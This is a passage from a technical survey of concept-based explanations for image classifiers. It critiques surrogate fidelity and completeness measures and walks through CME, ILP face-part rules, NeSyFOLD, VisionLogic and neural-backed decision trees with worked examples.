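One is errors in the concept predictions. CME's F1 score was about six points below the bottleneck model's, so better predictions were possible. The network may represent some concepts in a form that a simple model can't extract, or 15 photographs per species may have been too few. Refitting CME with more labelled photographs would help distinguish these explanations, but Kazhdan and colleagues leave that for future work.

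Another is a weak second stage. Logistic regression gives each concept a fixed weight for each species, so it can't express that a crest matters only on a small bird. It also receives only a "yes" or "no" for each concept from CME, while the network's layers can represent degrees. The bottleneck model had an advantage here because models of its type pass on raw concept scores, which can also leak information about the species (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026, *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*).

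Logistic regression is powerful enough to identify birds, since it reached 96.4 percent accuracy when Kazhdan and colleagues gave it the true concept labels. But a surrogate also has to reproduce the network's mistakes, and a model that identifies birds well can still be bad at that.

The bottleneck model had a fidelity of 77.5 percent, meaning it agreed with the network more often than the surrogate did, even though only the surrogate was trained to imitate the network. This happened because the bottleneck model was right more often than the surrogate, and the network is usually right too. Fidelity therefore can't show that two models reason alike, which was also Rudin's objection to surrogates on tabular data.

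The published figures are weak evidence that CME captured something about this particular network. Its surrogate agreed with the network on 74.4 percent of photographs but classified only 70.8 percent correctly, so both predicted the same wrong species on at least 3.6 percent. The network was wrong on 17.3 percent of photographs, so CME's surrogate reproduced at least a fifth of its mistakes. For the bottleneck model, the minimum is 1.8 percent of photographs, or about a tenth of the network's mistakes. These are only lower limits, and CME's fidelity varied by about three points between runs. Reporting fidelity separately for the photographs that the network gets wrong would be much more informative.

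### Correcting 32 concepts

Kazhdan and colleagues then asked which concepts would help most if the models predicted them perfectly. They ranked the concepts by their weights in the logistic regression over true labels. Working down this ranking, they replaced CME's predictions for more and more concepts with the true values, for both the training and the test photographs, and refitted the second stage each time. With 32 of the 112 concepts corrected, accuracy rose above 96 percent.

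They infer from this that the network itself could gain up to 14 points by learning to use these concepts. The same correction also improved the bottleneck model, so they add that the photographs don't contain enough information to learn the concepts.

However, the surrogate is right on 96.4 percent of photographs and the network on 82.7 percent, so the two can agree on at most 86.3 percent. Correcting the concepts therefore produced a better bird classifier but limited how well it could describe the network.

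The labels are also a problem because all the training photographs of a species have the same ones. If the test labels follow the same rule, supplying 32 true labels comes close to supplying the name of the species, and no surrogate over the true labels could match the network closely. Such a surrogate has to give the same answer for every photograph of a species, and a network with 82.7 percent accuracy almost certainly doesn't.

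Correcting a single concept by hand can still be useful to someone using the surrogate. A birdwatcher who sees "black cap: no" next to a photograph of a black-capped tern can change the value and see whether the surrogate's output changes, though the network's own output stays the same. Schmalwasser and colleagues warn that such corrections can go wrong when the predicted concept doesn't match what the person understands by its name.

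### Completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, propose a different test of whether a list of concepts is sufficient. They compute concept scores from one of the network's layers, rebuild the layer's activations from those scores alone, and pass the result through the rest of the original network. If the network is still about as accurate as before, the scores contain most of the information needed for its predictions.

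Let $v_c(x)$ be the concept scores, $g$ a function that turns them back into activations, $h$ the rest of the network and $a_r$ the accuracy of random guessing. The completeness score is

$$\eta = \frac{\sup_g P\big[y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(g(v_c(x)))\big] - a_r}{P\big[y = \arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\big] - a_r}$$

$\sup_g$ stands for the best possible choice of $g$. In practice, Yeh and colleagues train a small network with 500 hidden units as $g$. If a classifier with 50 classes is right on 90 percent of images, and on 81.2 percent after the replacement, random guessing would be right on 2 percent, so completeness is $(81.2 - 2)/(90 - 2) = 79.2/88 = 0.9$.

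Their main example shows why testing concepts one at a time isn't enough. A network answers "yes" if an odd number of $m$ independent yes-or-no concepts are true, and each is true half the time. Somebody who knows whether each concept but one is true can still only guess the network's answer, so a list missing one concept has a completeness of 0. Adding the missing concept raises it to 1.

This test is less likely than CME to fail because of a weak second stage, since the network's own later layers do most of that stage's computation. It could also be run on the 112 bird concepts, because the score works for concepts that people have labelled, as *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) explains. According to that paper, if the network's output can't be recovered from the concept scores, the network is probably using information outside the concepts. But badly trained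 concept models could also lower the score.

A high score is harder to interpret. The formula compares answers with the correct label $y$, not with the network's output, so it measures retained accuracy instead of fidelity. If we put CME's bird figures into it, with 0.5 percent for guessing among 200 species, we get $70.3/82.2 = 0.86$. That sounds good for a surrogate that contradicts the network on a quarter of the photographs. (CME doesn't use the network's later layers, so this isn't a true completeness score.)

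*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) works out the case of one yes-or-no concept and a two-class network, with the network's own output as the target. The main term of the score is then the accuracy of the best guess of that output from the concept alone. Suppose half of all birds have forked tails, and the network outputs "tern" for 90 percent of these and "gull" for 80 percent of the others. Guessing "tern" for forked tails and "gull" for the rest matches the network 85 percent of the time.

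The number of concepts can also understate how many inputs $g$ has available. Yeh and colleagues report a completeness of 0.97 for just four concepts in a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. But each concept has a separate score for every ten-word stretch of the review, so a 200-word review gives $g$ at least 80 scores.

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) object to this kind of hidden complexity. They argue that a surrogate should be as simple as possible because it stands for the reasoning a reader must do to get from the concepts to the output. They also want the surrogate to use the importance that the explanation assigns to each concept, and they want to count errors on every class. The completeness score meets none of these requirements. A reader sees a short list of concepts with their importance, but the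 score comes from a small neural network that ignores the importance values.

They propose a check that any such measure should pass: replacing more of an explanation with random concepts should lower its score. Only their own measure, which uses a linear surrogate, passed. By that measure, several explanation methods with good published scores were unfaithful. All of these methods find their concepts without labels, so the result doesn't cover CME, but the check would be easy to run on it.

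Kůr and colleagues keep the idea of completeness but measure the distance to the network's output instead of the correct label. They prove that

$$\text{completeness error} \;\le\; \text{fidelity error} \;\le\; L \times \text{reconstruction error}$$

The reconstruction error is the typical difference between a layer's activations and the version rebuilt from the concepts. The fidelity error is the resulting difference in the network's output. The completeness error is the output error that remains with the best possible second stage. $L$ is the largest factor by which the later layers can magnify a change. If $L$ is 3 and the reconstruction error is 0.1, the fidelity and completeness errors are both at most 0.3.

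This guarantee is only about information. If we used the activations themselves as the "concepts", all these errors would be zero, but people would not be able to understand the concepts.

### Splitting a class score into concepts

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, don't train a surrogate on the network's outputs at all. They take the weights with which the last layer computes a class score, and write them as a sum of concept vectors and a remainder:

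$$w = s_1q_1 + \dots + s_nq_n + r$$

Suppose the weights for "tern" are $(3, 1)$ and the vector for "forked tail" is $(1, 0)$. The tail then gets the coefficient 3, and the remainder is $(0, 1)$. For an image with activations $(2, 4)$, the score is 10, of which the tail contributes 6 and the remainder 4. Zhou and colleagues add one concept at a time, choosing the one that shrinks the remainder most. They allow only positive coefficients because people find negated concepts harder to understand.

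The most useful part of this method is the remainder, which shows how much of the score the concepts fail to explain. In one photograph of a topiary garden, "hedge" contributed 21 percent of the score, "palm" 8 percent and the remainder 46 percent. For a network that recognises scenes, the remainder averaged 65.9 percent, even with 660 concepts available. Zhou and colleagues conclude that most of the network's behaviour lies outside their concepts. They doubt that a longer list would necessarily fix this, since a network may use features that have no name.

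Schwalbe calls the result a local linear surrogate. The term fits when several layers follow the one that Zhou and colleagues analyse, because the coefficients then change from image to image. If only one linear layer follows, the coefficients for a class are the same for every image.

### Weights that change with every image

A network may rely on the head to recognise a standing bird and on the wings to recognise a flying one. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively*, therefore let the weights of their additive surrogate depend on the image $I$:

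$$\hat{y} \approx \alpha_1(I)\,y_1 + \dots + \alpha_n(I)\,y_n + b$$

Each $y_i$ is a concept output, and $\alpha_i(I)\,y_i$ is its contribution to the network's score $\hat{y}$. A second neural network, with 152 layers, computes the weights $\alpha_i(I)$. It is trained only on the first network's scores, not on the correct answers. In one experiment, the surrogate explained facial attributes such as "young" in terms of 39 other attributes. Its average accuracy was 85.9 percent, compared with 90.2 percent for the first network.

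The sum is easy to read, but the process that produces its weights is not interpretable. The weights can also make almost any concept seem sufficient to explain the network's score. If the score is 6 and the output for "forked tail" is 0.5, a weight of 12 matches the score exactly, whether or not the network uses tails. Chen and colleagues found that their surrogate tended to rely on very few concepts. To prevent this, they pushed the weights early in training towards rough estimates of how strongly the network's score responds to each concept.

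They tested the effect on networks that recognise animals. To get a reference value for the contribution of a body part, such as a dog's eyes, they removed the filters for that part and measured the drop in the network's score. The average error of the surrogate's contributions was 0.164 without the rough estimates and 0.089 with them, though the two versions differed by only about one point in accuracy. Two surrogates can thus be almost equally accurate but give quite different explanations, and the researchers had to remove filters from the network to find out which explanations were better.

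### A student for a closed network

CME and the method of Zhou and colleagues both need access to the network's layers. In *Towards Black-Box Explainability with Gaussian Discriminant Knowledge Distillation*, Haselhoff, Kronenberger and colleagues explain a person detector using only its inputs and confidence scores. A separate network, trained on more than 100,000 labelled image crops, detects six body parts: torso, hand, foot, leg, arm and head.

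Haselhoff and colleagues' student model has two bell curves for each part, one for the part's scores in images with a person and one for its scores in images without. The part contributes the logarithm of the ratio of the two curves' heights at its score. If a head score of 8 has a density of 0.10 with a person and 0.02 without one, the head contributes $\log 5 = 1.6$ in favour of "person". Another network shifts the curves for each image so that the student's output matches the detector's, and a penalty discourages large shifts. They added the penalty because they thought Chen and colleagues' weights were too loosely constrained.

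The student's confidence had a correlation of 0.81 with the detector's. The correlation was still 0.69 without the shifts, when the model doesn't imitate the detector at all. So, as with the birds, much of the agreement came from two models doing the same task. Because a separate network identifies the body parts, the explanation can't show whether the detector itself represents heads or arms.

*ConceptDistil* (2022) also works without access to the network's layers, but trains a single model jointly to predict the concepts and imitate the closed network's scores. A weight $\lambda$ balances the two tasks. Training for closer imitation could damage concept predictions that the model had already learned correctly, so fidelity may improve while the inputs represent the concepts less accurately.

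### Recent trees and tests

Decision trees over concepts are also used to make decisions directly. *ConceptTree* (2026) describes a tree that chooses a robot's next skill using concept values another model predicts from the camera image. The tree can also receive the previous step's concept values, so it can test what has changed. Training the concept layer and the tree took less than two minutes per task. The tree isn't a surrogate, because it learns from examples of the right skill rather than from another network's outputs.

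For networks already in use, the more important recent work goes beyond testing agreement. *Why Fake?* (2026) studies detectors of faked images, and splits the activations in one layer into a neutral part and a list of concept values. The test replaces one image's concept values with those of a second image and feeds the result back into the detector. If the detector depends on these concepts, its output should match its output for the second image. The paper reports strong evidence that the detector's decisions depend mainly on the concepts.

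No one has run this test on CME's bird surrogate. It can't be run on the bottleneck model that agreed with the network 77.5 percent of the time, because that model's concepts belong to a different network. Passing the test also wouldn't show that the concepts are named correctly, because a direction may mix two concepts, as with TCAV.

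## Logical rules over face parts and their positions

Most of the surrogates over concepts so far take a list of what an image contains, which isn't enough when the network's answer depends on where things are. Rabold and two colleagues, including Schwalbe, start from the same premise that a symbolic surrogate needs symbolic inputs. They invented a task in which position matters, located the relevant parts with concept models, and used logical rules about the parts' positions as the surrogate.

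### Faces with misplaced parts

The Picasso dataset consists of collages that Rabold and colleagues made from photographs of faces. They covered the eyes, nose and mouth with a skin-like texture and pasted in parts from other photographs. The parts are in their normal positions in the positive class and swapped in the negative class, so a mouth may be where an eye should be. Both classes contain pasted parts, so traces of editing can't be used to tell them apart.

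Every image has one nose, one mouth and two eyes. A surrogate with the inputs "nose", "mouth" and "eye" would receive the same values for every image, so it would always give the same output. The classes are equally common, so its fidelity to a network that solves the task would be about 50 percent, however complicated the surrogate was. A heatmap that highlights all four parts wouldn't separate the classes either.

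### From an image to a list of facts

Rabold and colleagues used concept models like Net2Vec's, but gave them a window of several neighbouring positions. For each concept, they had 500 images with masks and kept the network layer where the concept worked best.

The rules need a position for each face part, so the method has to derive one from the area that a concept model marks. For the nose and the mouth, it keeps only the largest connected region and takes the point midway between its edges. For the eyes, it keeps the two largest regions. It then compares every pair of parts. Part A is `top_of` part B if A is higher and the horizontal distance between them is at most twice the vertical distance. The definition of `left_of` is the same with horizontal and vertical swapped. A part can therefore be both above another part and to the left of it.

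Suppose the concept models mark these regions in a correct face, with $y$ counted in pixels from the top of the image:

| Part | Range of $x$ | Range of $y$ | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye `e1` | 65–95 | 77–93 | (80, 85) |
| Eye `e2` | 129–159 | 77–93 | (144, 85) |
| Nose `n` | 98–126 | 105–145 | (112, 125) |
| Mouth `m` | 84–140 | 160–180 | (112, 170) |

The first eye is 40 pixels above the nose and 32 pixels to its left. Since 32 is less than twice 40, the eye is above the nose, and since 40 is less than twice 32, it is also to the left of the nose. It is 85 pixels above the mouth and 32 to the left. That makes it `top_of` the mouth but not `left_of` it, because 85 is more than twice 32. The whole image becomes 16 facts:

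```
contains(f1, e1).  isa(e1, eye).
contains(f1, e2).  isa(e2, eye).
contains(f1, n).   isa(n, nose).
contains(f1, m).   isa(m, mouth).
top_of(e1, n).     top_of(e2, n).    top_of(n, m).
top_of(e1, m).     top_of(e2, m).
left_of(e1, e2).   left_of(e1, n).   left_of(n, e2).
```

There is no need for `right_of` or `bottom_of`, which would only repeat the same relations in reverse.

### From facts to a rule

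Inductive logic programming (ILP) searches for logical rules that cover a set of positive examples and exclude the negative ones. Each rule is a Horn clause, in which a single conclusion follows if all the conditions hold. Here the positive examples are images that the network classifies as correct faces, so the rules describe the network's output, not the true labels.

Rabold and colleagues used a general ILP program called Aleph. It picks a positive example and writes the most specific rule that covers it. For the face above, that rule would have all 16 facts as conditions, with variables in place of the names `f1`, `e1` and so on. Aleph then looks for a more general rule that keeps only some of the conditions. A rule that required only a nose with something above it would also cover a face whose nose and mouth are swapped. Requiring the nose to be above the mouth excludes that face. Aleph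 then removes the examples that the finished rule covers and starts again with one of the rest.

For VGG16, a convolutional network, the result was a single rule:

```
face(F) :- contains(F, A), isa(A, nose),
           contains(F, B), isa(B, mouth), top_of(A, B),
           contains(F, C), top_of(C, A).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and capital letters stand for any image or part. An image is a face if it contains a nose above a mouth and some third part above the nose. The face in the example satisfies the rule when A is `n`, B is `m` and C is either eye. The rule doesn't specify what kind of part C is, but only an eye can fill that role.

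Variables let one rule apply to either eye, or to any number of parts. A decision tree would need a ready-made column such as "at least one eye is above the nose". With four parts, all the useful columns are easy to write out, so the Picasso task doesn't strictly need ILP. ILP would have a larger advantage for buildings with an unknown number of windows.

### Nearly perfect fidelity

The experiment used three networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNeXt-50, which had already learned from ImageNet. Rabold and colleagues trained their later layers on 18,002 Picasso images. On 1,998 test images, half from each class, all three were more than 99 percent accurate. For each network, Aleph learned from 100 of these test images, and the researchers then compared the rule with the network on all 1,998:

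| Network | Fidelity | Images where rule and network differ | Condition on the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99.05% | 19 | A part is above the nose, to the left of the nose, and above the mouth |
| VGG16 | 99.60% | 8 | The nose is above the mouth, and a part is above the nose |
| ResNeXt-50 | 99.75% | 5 | Same as VGG16 |

Testing on images Aleph learned from is bad practice, but it makes little difference here. Even if all 19 of AlexNet's mismatches were among the 1,898 images Aleph didn't learn from, fidelity on those would still be 99.0 percent.

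The masks were much less accurate than the rules. In AlexNet, the intersection over union was 0.228 for the nose and 0.239 for the mouth. If the predicted and true areas are equally large, 0.228 means about 37 percent of each overlaps the other. The best figure for the eyes was 0.350, in VGG16. But the rules use only rough directions between midpoints, so in the example, the nose's position could be wrong by 20 pixels up, down or sideways without changing the output of VGG16's rule.

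The rule for VGG16 leaves out the second eye, but it still picks out exactly the correct arrangement in this dataset. The four parts can fill the four places in 12 different ways, since the eyes are interchangeable, and only one of these is correct. The places for the eyes are level with each other, so there are only three heights. If something is above the nose and the nose is above the mouth, the nose must be in the middle and the mouth at the bottom, which leaves the two upper places for the eyes. Outside this dataset, the rule would also accept a face with its second eye on the chin.

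AlexNet's rule is more fragile because it never compares the nose with the mouth. If these two swap places in the example, the first eye is 85 pixels above the nose and 32 to its left. That is too steep to count as `left_of`, so the rule correctly rejects the image. But if the eyes were 90 pixels apart instead of 64, the horizontal distance would be 45, the eye would count as `left_of` the nose, and the rule would wrongly accept the image. This could account for some of the 19 mismatches.

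### Does the rule describe the network or the task?

High fidelity is weak evidence in this experiment, as on other easy tasks. Somebody who had never seen the networks could write "the eyes are above the nose and the nose is above the mouth" and match each network's output on about 99 percent of images. Unsurprisingly, then, two different networks ended up with the same rule.

The networks might use absolute positions instead of relations. If the faces are roughly centred, a network could produce the same outputs by checking for a mouth in the lower part of the image and a nose in the middle, without relating the two. Rabold and colleagues did not try moving whole faces towards the edge of the picture, which would help to separate these explanations because it changes every absolute position but none of the relations. They also did not train a network on a spoiled dataset, for instance one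 where the mouth is always misplaced in the negative class, to see whether Aleph finds a rule about the mouth alone.

The concept models show only that the networks' layers contain enough information to locate the parts roughly, not that the later layers use it.

The researchers also chose the vocabulary. They made a dataset where the answer depends on the relative positions of eyes, nose and mouth, and gave Aleph exactly those parts and relations. They acknowledge that their concepts may not match those a network uses, and suggest starting with a much larger list, since ILP is good at discarding irrelevant facts. That would be a harder and more informative test. They argue that heatmaps can't express relations, negation, quantities or feature values such as a closed eye. Of these, the learned rules contain only relations, and the experiment doesn't require the others.

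Keeping only the largest region works because every image contains exactly one nose and one mouth. If a concept model wrongly marks a large patch of cheek as "nose", the true nose is left out of the facts. In a photograph of two people, the method might combine one person's nose with the other's mouth. The concept models also assume that a part has about the same size in every image.

Rabold and colleagues also chose the 100 training images specially. To describe the network's decision boundary, they took the 50 images in each predicted class where its confidence was closest to 0.5. This is sensible when there are only a few examples to learn from. But they report that the selected images still had confidences as extreme as 0 and 1, so the networks must have been almost certain about nearly all the others, and few images can have been close to the boundary.

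Rabold and colleagues present this as a simple proof-of-concept experiment on constructed images. It succeeds because it shows that a surrogate can represent a spatial condition that no list of parts could express, using inputs that come from the network itself.

### Rules over filters

Later work on extracting rules from image networks moved to real photographs, but its rules mostly left out positions. *ERIC* (2020) describes an early system that approximates a convolutional network with a logic program whose conditions refer to individual filters. In the best case, the program was on average 10 percent less accurate than the network.

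The best-known successor is *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024). It measures how strongly each filter in the last convolutional layer responds to a whole image, and uses a threshold to convert each response to a yes or no. A rule-learning algorithm then finds an ordered list of rules with exceptions, such as "bathroom if there is a bathtub and no bed". These rules replace all the layers after the last convolutional layer.

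At first the rules identify filters only by number. To name a filter, NeSyFOLD takes the ten images that activate it most strongly and checks which labelled objects lie in the areas where it is active. If several objects have similar scores, the filter gets all their names, as in "cabinets1 door1". Padalkar and colleagues checked these names by hand and counted a name as right if at least one of its objects was visible in the active area. Filters with more object names did better on this test, but a condition that means "cabinet or door or drawer" is also less informative.

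The survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes NeSyFOLD as a form of ILP, but the only variable in NeSyFOLD's rules is the image. The rules can therefore express that a bathroom contains a tub and a sink, but not that the tub is left of the sink. They could succeed on the Picasso faces only if some filter happened to respond to an arrangement of parts, such as an eye directly above a nose.

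The table gives each system's fidelity, with the size of its rule set (the total number of conditions) in brackets. The rooms are photographs of bathrooms, bedrooms, kitchens and so on:

| System | 2 rooms | 3 rooms | 5 rooms | 10 rooms | 43 traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERIC | 89% (52) | 82% (118) | 65% (171) | 39% (208) | 73% (626) |
| NeSyFOLD | 93% (28) | 85% (49) | 67% (131) | 46% (131) | 75% (418) |
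| NeSyFOLD, sparse filters | 93% (12) | 87% (16) | 70% (30) | 49% (65) | 85% (99) |
| Filters trained to be yes or no (2025) | 98% (5) | 95% (7) | 75% (8) | 63% (29) | 95% (43) |

Fidelity falls quickly as the number of room classes grows. With ten classes, NeSyFOLD's rules disagreed with the network on more than half of the photographs. Padalkar and colleagues attribute the decline to the information lost when more filters become yes-or-no values. The traffic signs, which have clear shapes and edges, were easier despite having many more classes.

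One remedy, described in *Using Logic Programming and Kernel Grouping for Improving Interpretability* (2024), is to group filters that respond to similar areas before converting them to yes-or-no values. The figures for sparse filters come from a network retrained so that only a few filters respond strongly to each class.

### Training the network to suit the rules

The last row of the table comes from *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* (Padalkar, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Their method pushes the filters towards yes-or-no values while the network is still learning, so the later conversion loses less. Averaged over seven datasets, their best version had a fidelity of 87 percent with 17 conditions, compared with 80 percent and 36 conditions for NeSyFOLD with sparse filters. The networks were equally accurate on average.

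The method can't explain a network that is already in use, though, because it has to train the network itself. Before training, the best version randomly assigns a few filters to each class. The training target for a filter assigned to "bathroom" is then 1 for every photograph of a bathroom, even one with no visible toilet, and 0 for every class it isn't assigned to. NeSyFOLD's labelling might name such a filter "toilet", and the filters tend to be most active around toilets and sinks. But the filter's training target is the class, so the rule "bathroom if toilet" could amount to "bathroom if bathroom", an extreme form of leakage.

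Another version trained the network only on these targets, not to classify images. Its rules were 79 percent accurate on average, slightly better than those of NeSyFOLD with sparse filters, but their fidelity was 24 percent. Padalkar and colleagues note that these rules are a stand-alone model that doesn't follow the original network.

They measure readability by the size of the rule set, citing experiments in which people found larger sets harder to interpret. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) also warns that understanding drops sharply as the number of predicates (yes-or-no conditions) grows.

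### Rules from vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and combines information from all the patches in each layer. It has no filters that respond to one small area, so NeSyFOLD doesn't apply directly. In *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, Padalkar and Gupta (2025) replaced the last layer of such a network with 128 units trained to give values near 0 or 1, to be mostly inactive, and to give similar values for images of the same class.

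The rules averaged 98 percent accuracy on the same seven datasets with only about 12 conditions, compared with 92.9 percent for an ordinary transformer. With ten rooms, the rules reached 94 percent and the transformer 76 percent. Padalkar and Gupta don't report fidelity, and it isn't clear what the rules should be faithful to, because they are the last stage of a new classifier rather than a description of the ordinary transformer.

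The rule sets also contain hardly more distinct units than there are classes: three for three rooms, 12 for ten rooms and 44 for 43 traffic signs. That is what one would expect if most units detect a class and not a part of one, and the training encourages each unit to respond mainly to one class. For bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, the rules, applied in order, are:

1. If there is a bed, output "bedroom".
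2. If there is no "water cooler, tray, refrigerator, range", output "bathroom".
3. If there is a refrigerator, output "kitchen".

These rules classify 99 percent of the test photographs correctly. But they don't refer to baths or sinks, and they would presumably classify a photograph of a beach as a bathroom. Padalkar and Gupta found that the "bed" unit responded to beds, while the other two responded to mixtures of things, and they warn that some of the names are misleading.

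In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) leave the network unchanged, which makes their method more useful for auditing. They study four networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, including two transformers. For each image, they rank the values that enter the last layer by how much they add to the score of the predicted class. They then add these contributions one at a time, in that order, until the predicted class has the highest score. Half of the images needed no more than one value in ResNet-50, three in a standard vision transformer and seven in the Swin transformer.

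Each selected value becomes a predicate, which is true when the value passes a threshold for that class. To find out what a predicate refers to, Geng and colleagues blur parts of the image until the predicate becomes false. This is better evidence than a heatmap because it tests whether the region matters to the predicate, although the blurring itself may also affect the network. People still name the predicates by looking at the regions, and one predicate can cover several things. In ResNet-50, the same value responds to fox ears and church tops, perhaps because both are triangular.

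This selection guarantees a match with the network's prediction, so the match can't count as a test of fidelity. The predicates also can't classify a new image by themselves, because the method needs the network's prediction before it can choose them. In a study with 465 participants, Geng and colleagues tested whether their explanations help people predict a network's output on new images. On huskies and wolves, where the network was biased, people who had seen the explanations were right about 85 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for people who had seen none. On two species of fox, the explanations didn't help, and accuracy was slightly lower with them than without.

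None of these later systems takes the relative positions of parts as input. Adding such an input may be harder for transformers than for the networks that Rabold and colleagues used. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) reports that a method for splitting a network's internal values into named concepts could locate object parts in convolutional networks. In a vision transformer, the method rebuilt the internal values with an accuracy of 0.98, but its concept maps spread over the image instead of marking particular parts. The midpoint of such a map is little help in locating a nose. Concept models that learn from masks, as in the Picasso experiment, might do better, because they are trained to mark the right place.

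## Neural-backed decision trees and concepts found without labels

Rabold and colleagues needed 500 images with masks for every face part. Nobody has masks for all the parts and textures that might matter in ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Many researchers therefore look for structure inside a network first and name it afterwards, or have another AI model do the labelling. Both approaches save a lot of work, but somebody still has to check that the names fit.

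### A decision tree built from the last layer

The last layer of an image classifier usually has one list of weights per class. A class's score is the inner product of its weights with the features $x$ that the earlier layers compute. In *NBDT*, Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) turn this layer into a "neural-backed decision tree":

1. Scale every class's weight vector to length 1.
2. Join the most similar vectors, then the most similar groups, until one tree contains all the classes.
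3. Give each inner node the average of the vectors of the classes below it.
4. At each node, take the inner product of $x$ with each child's vector, and turn the results into probabilities with a softmax.
5. Multiply the probabilities along each path, and output the class with the highest product.

Suppose a network has four classes and four features. The first image has the features $(1, 1.1, 2, 0.2)$ and the second has $(1, 1.5, 2, 0.2)$:

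| Class | Weights | Score, first image | Score, second image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tern | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Gull | (2, 0, −1, 0) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Car | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Truck | (0, 2, 0, −1) | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The four vectors have the same length, so scaling them changes nothing important. The inner product is 3 for tern and gull, 3 for car and truck, and 0 for any bird and any vehicle. The tree therefore splits into birds, with the average vector $(2, 0, 0, 0)$, and vehicles, with the average vector $(0, 2, 0, 0)$.

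For the first image, birds score 2.0 and vehicles 2.2, so the root gives birds a probability of 0.45. Among the birds, tern has a probability of 0.98. The overall probability is $0.45 \times 0.98 = 0.44$ for tern and $0.55 \times 0.60 = 0.33$ for car, so the tree outputs "tern", as the network does. A tree that followed the likelier branch at each node would have chosen vehicles at the root and output "car".

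The tree and the network disagree on the second image. The network gives "tern" a probability of 0.57. In the tree, birds score 2 and vehicles score 3, so "tern" gets 0.26 and "car" gets 0.44. "Tern" is less likely in the tree because the low score for "gull" lowers the score of the branch they share.

The inner product with an average equals the average of the inner products, so each node compares the average scores of two groups of classes. The whole tree can therefore run on the network's class scores alone.

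### Retraining the network to fit the tree

Ordinary training separates single classes, and nothing in it makes the group averages useful. Wan and colleagues therefore add a second term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_t\,\text{CE}(D_{\text{network}}, y) + \omega_t\,\text{CE}(D_{\text{tree}}, y)$$

CE is cross-entropy, $y$ is the correct label, and the two $D$s are the class probabilities from the ordinary last layer and from the tree. The weight $\omega_t$ starts at zero and grows during training. For ResNet18, a fairly small convolutional network, the extra term made a large difference:

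| Dataset | Classes | Original network | Tree without the extra term | Tree with the extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.97% | 94.38% | 94.82% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 75.92% | 61.93% | 77.09% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 64.13% | 45.51% | 64.23% |

On the full ImageNet, a tree built on EfficientNet reached 76.60 percent accuracy, compared with 77.23 percent for the original network. This is a very good result for a decision tree on photographs. By comparison, Frosst and Hinton's tree over pixels lost more than two points on handwritten digits.

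It is unclear whether this counts as distillation. The tree without the extra term approximates part of a given network, but poorly. On CIFAR-100, their accuracies differ by 14 points, so the tree and the network agree on at most 86 percent of images. The accurate trees belong to different networks. Wan and colleagues retrained from scratch where they could, and fine-tuned an existing network only when they couldn't reproduce its accuracy. Both terms of the loss use the correct labels, and neither uses the original network's outputs. After this training, even ResNet18's ordinary last layer was more accurate on CIFAR-100, at 76.96 percent, so the network itself had changed.

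The result is therefore a new classifier with a tree at the end, and the published figures don't show how closely it agrees with the original network.

The tree's shape is also weaker evidence about the original network than it appears. When the researchers took the tree from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was still 74.08 percent. A network can apparently adapt to a grouping that was not derived from its own weights. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) builds similar trees and includes a useful control for this, a tree clustered from random vectors.

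Even in the retrained network, the path does not fully explain the answer, because the tree compares whole paths and can choose one that starts with the less likely branch at the root, as with the first image above. Always following the likelier branch would avoid this, but with a larger network, WideResNet, it lowered accuracy on TinyImageNet from 67.72 to 64.39 percent.

### Names from WordNet

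The nodes start without names, so Wan and colleagues name each one after the most specific WordNet category that all the classes below it share. The parent of "cat" and "dog", for example, becomes "mammal". This works only if the network groups classes the way WordNet does. A network may instead group birds with planes because both appear against the sky, or fish with boats because both appear against water, and WordNet has no category based on the background for either pair. A less accurate network, ResNet10, grouped frogs, cats and airplanes together.

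The researchers treat a name as a hypothesis and test it. They collect images from classes the network never saw in training, send them through the node, and count how many go to the child that the name predicts. An elephant should go to "animal", for example. With a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the root's split into animals and vehicles was right for 80 to 95 percent of such images. With ResNet18 and images from TinyImageNet, the results were lower:

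| Names of the two branches | Images sent to the predicted branch |
|---|---|
| Animal or vehicle | 74.79% |
| Carnivore or ungulate | 67.78% |
| Placental or vertebrate | 54.89% |

The result for the last pair is barely better than chance if the two groups are equally common. The pair also isn't a sensible contrast, since all placental mammals are vertebrates.

This is a good test because new images can show that a node's name is wrong. They can also reveal what the node responds to instead. The tree sent 88 percent of seashore photographs to a branch for vehicles with blue surroundings, although the photographs show no vehicle. A reader who saw only the word "vehicle" would not expect this result.

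A node resembles a symbol in that a person can check whether "animal" is true of a photograph, which isn't possible with a pixel. But the node's value is only an average of class scores. The path "animal, mammal, cat" shows which alternatives the tree ruled out and where it was unsure, without giving a reason for choosing "cat", such as whiskers or fur. The names label groups of outputs, while a surrogate in Schwalbe's sense needs meaningful inputs.

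Language models now write such names too. *Concept Flow Models* gives a language model the class names below each node and asks for short, mutually exclusive group names. These probably read better than "placental or vertebrate", but they are based only on class names, not on images, so they need the same test.

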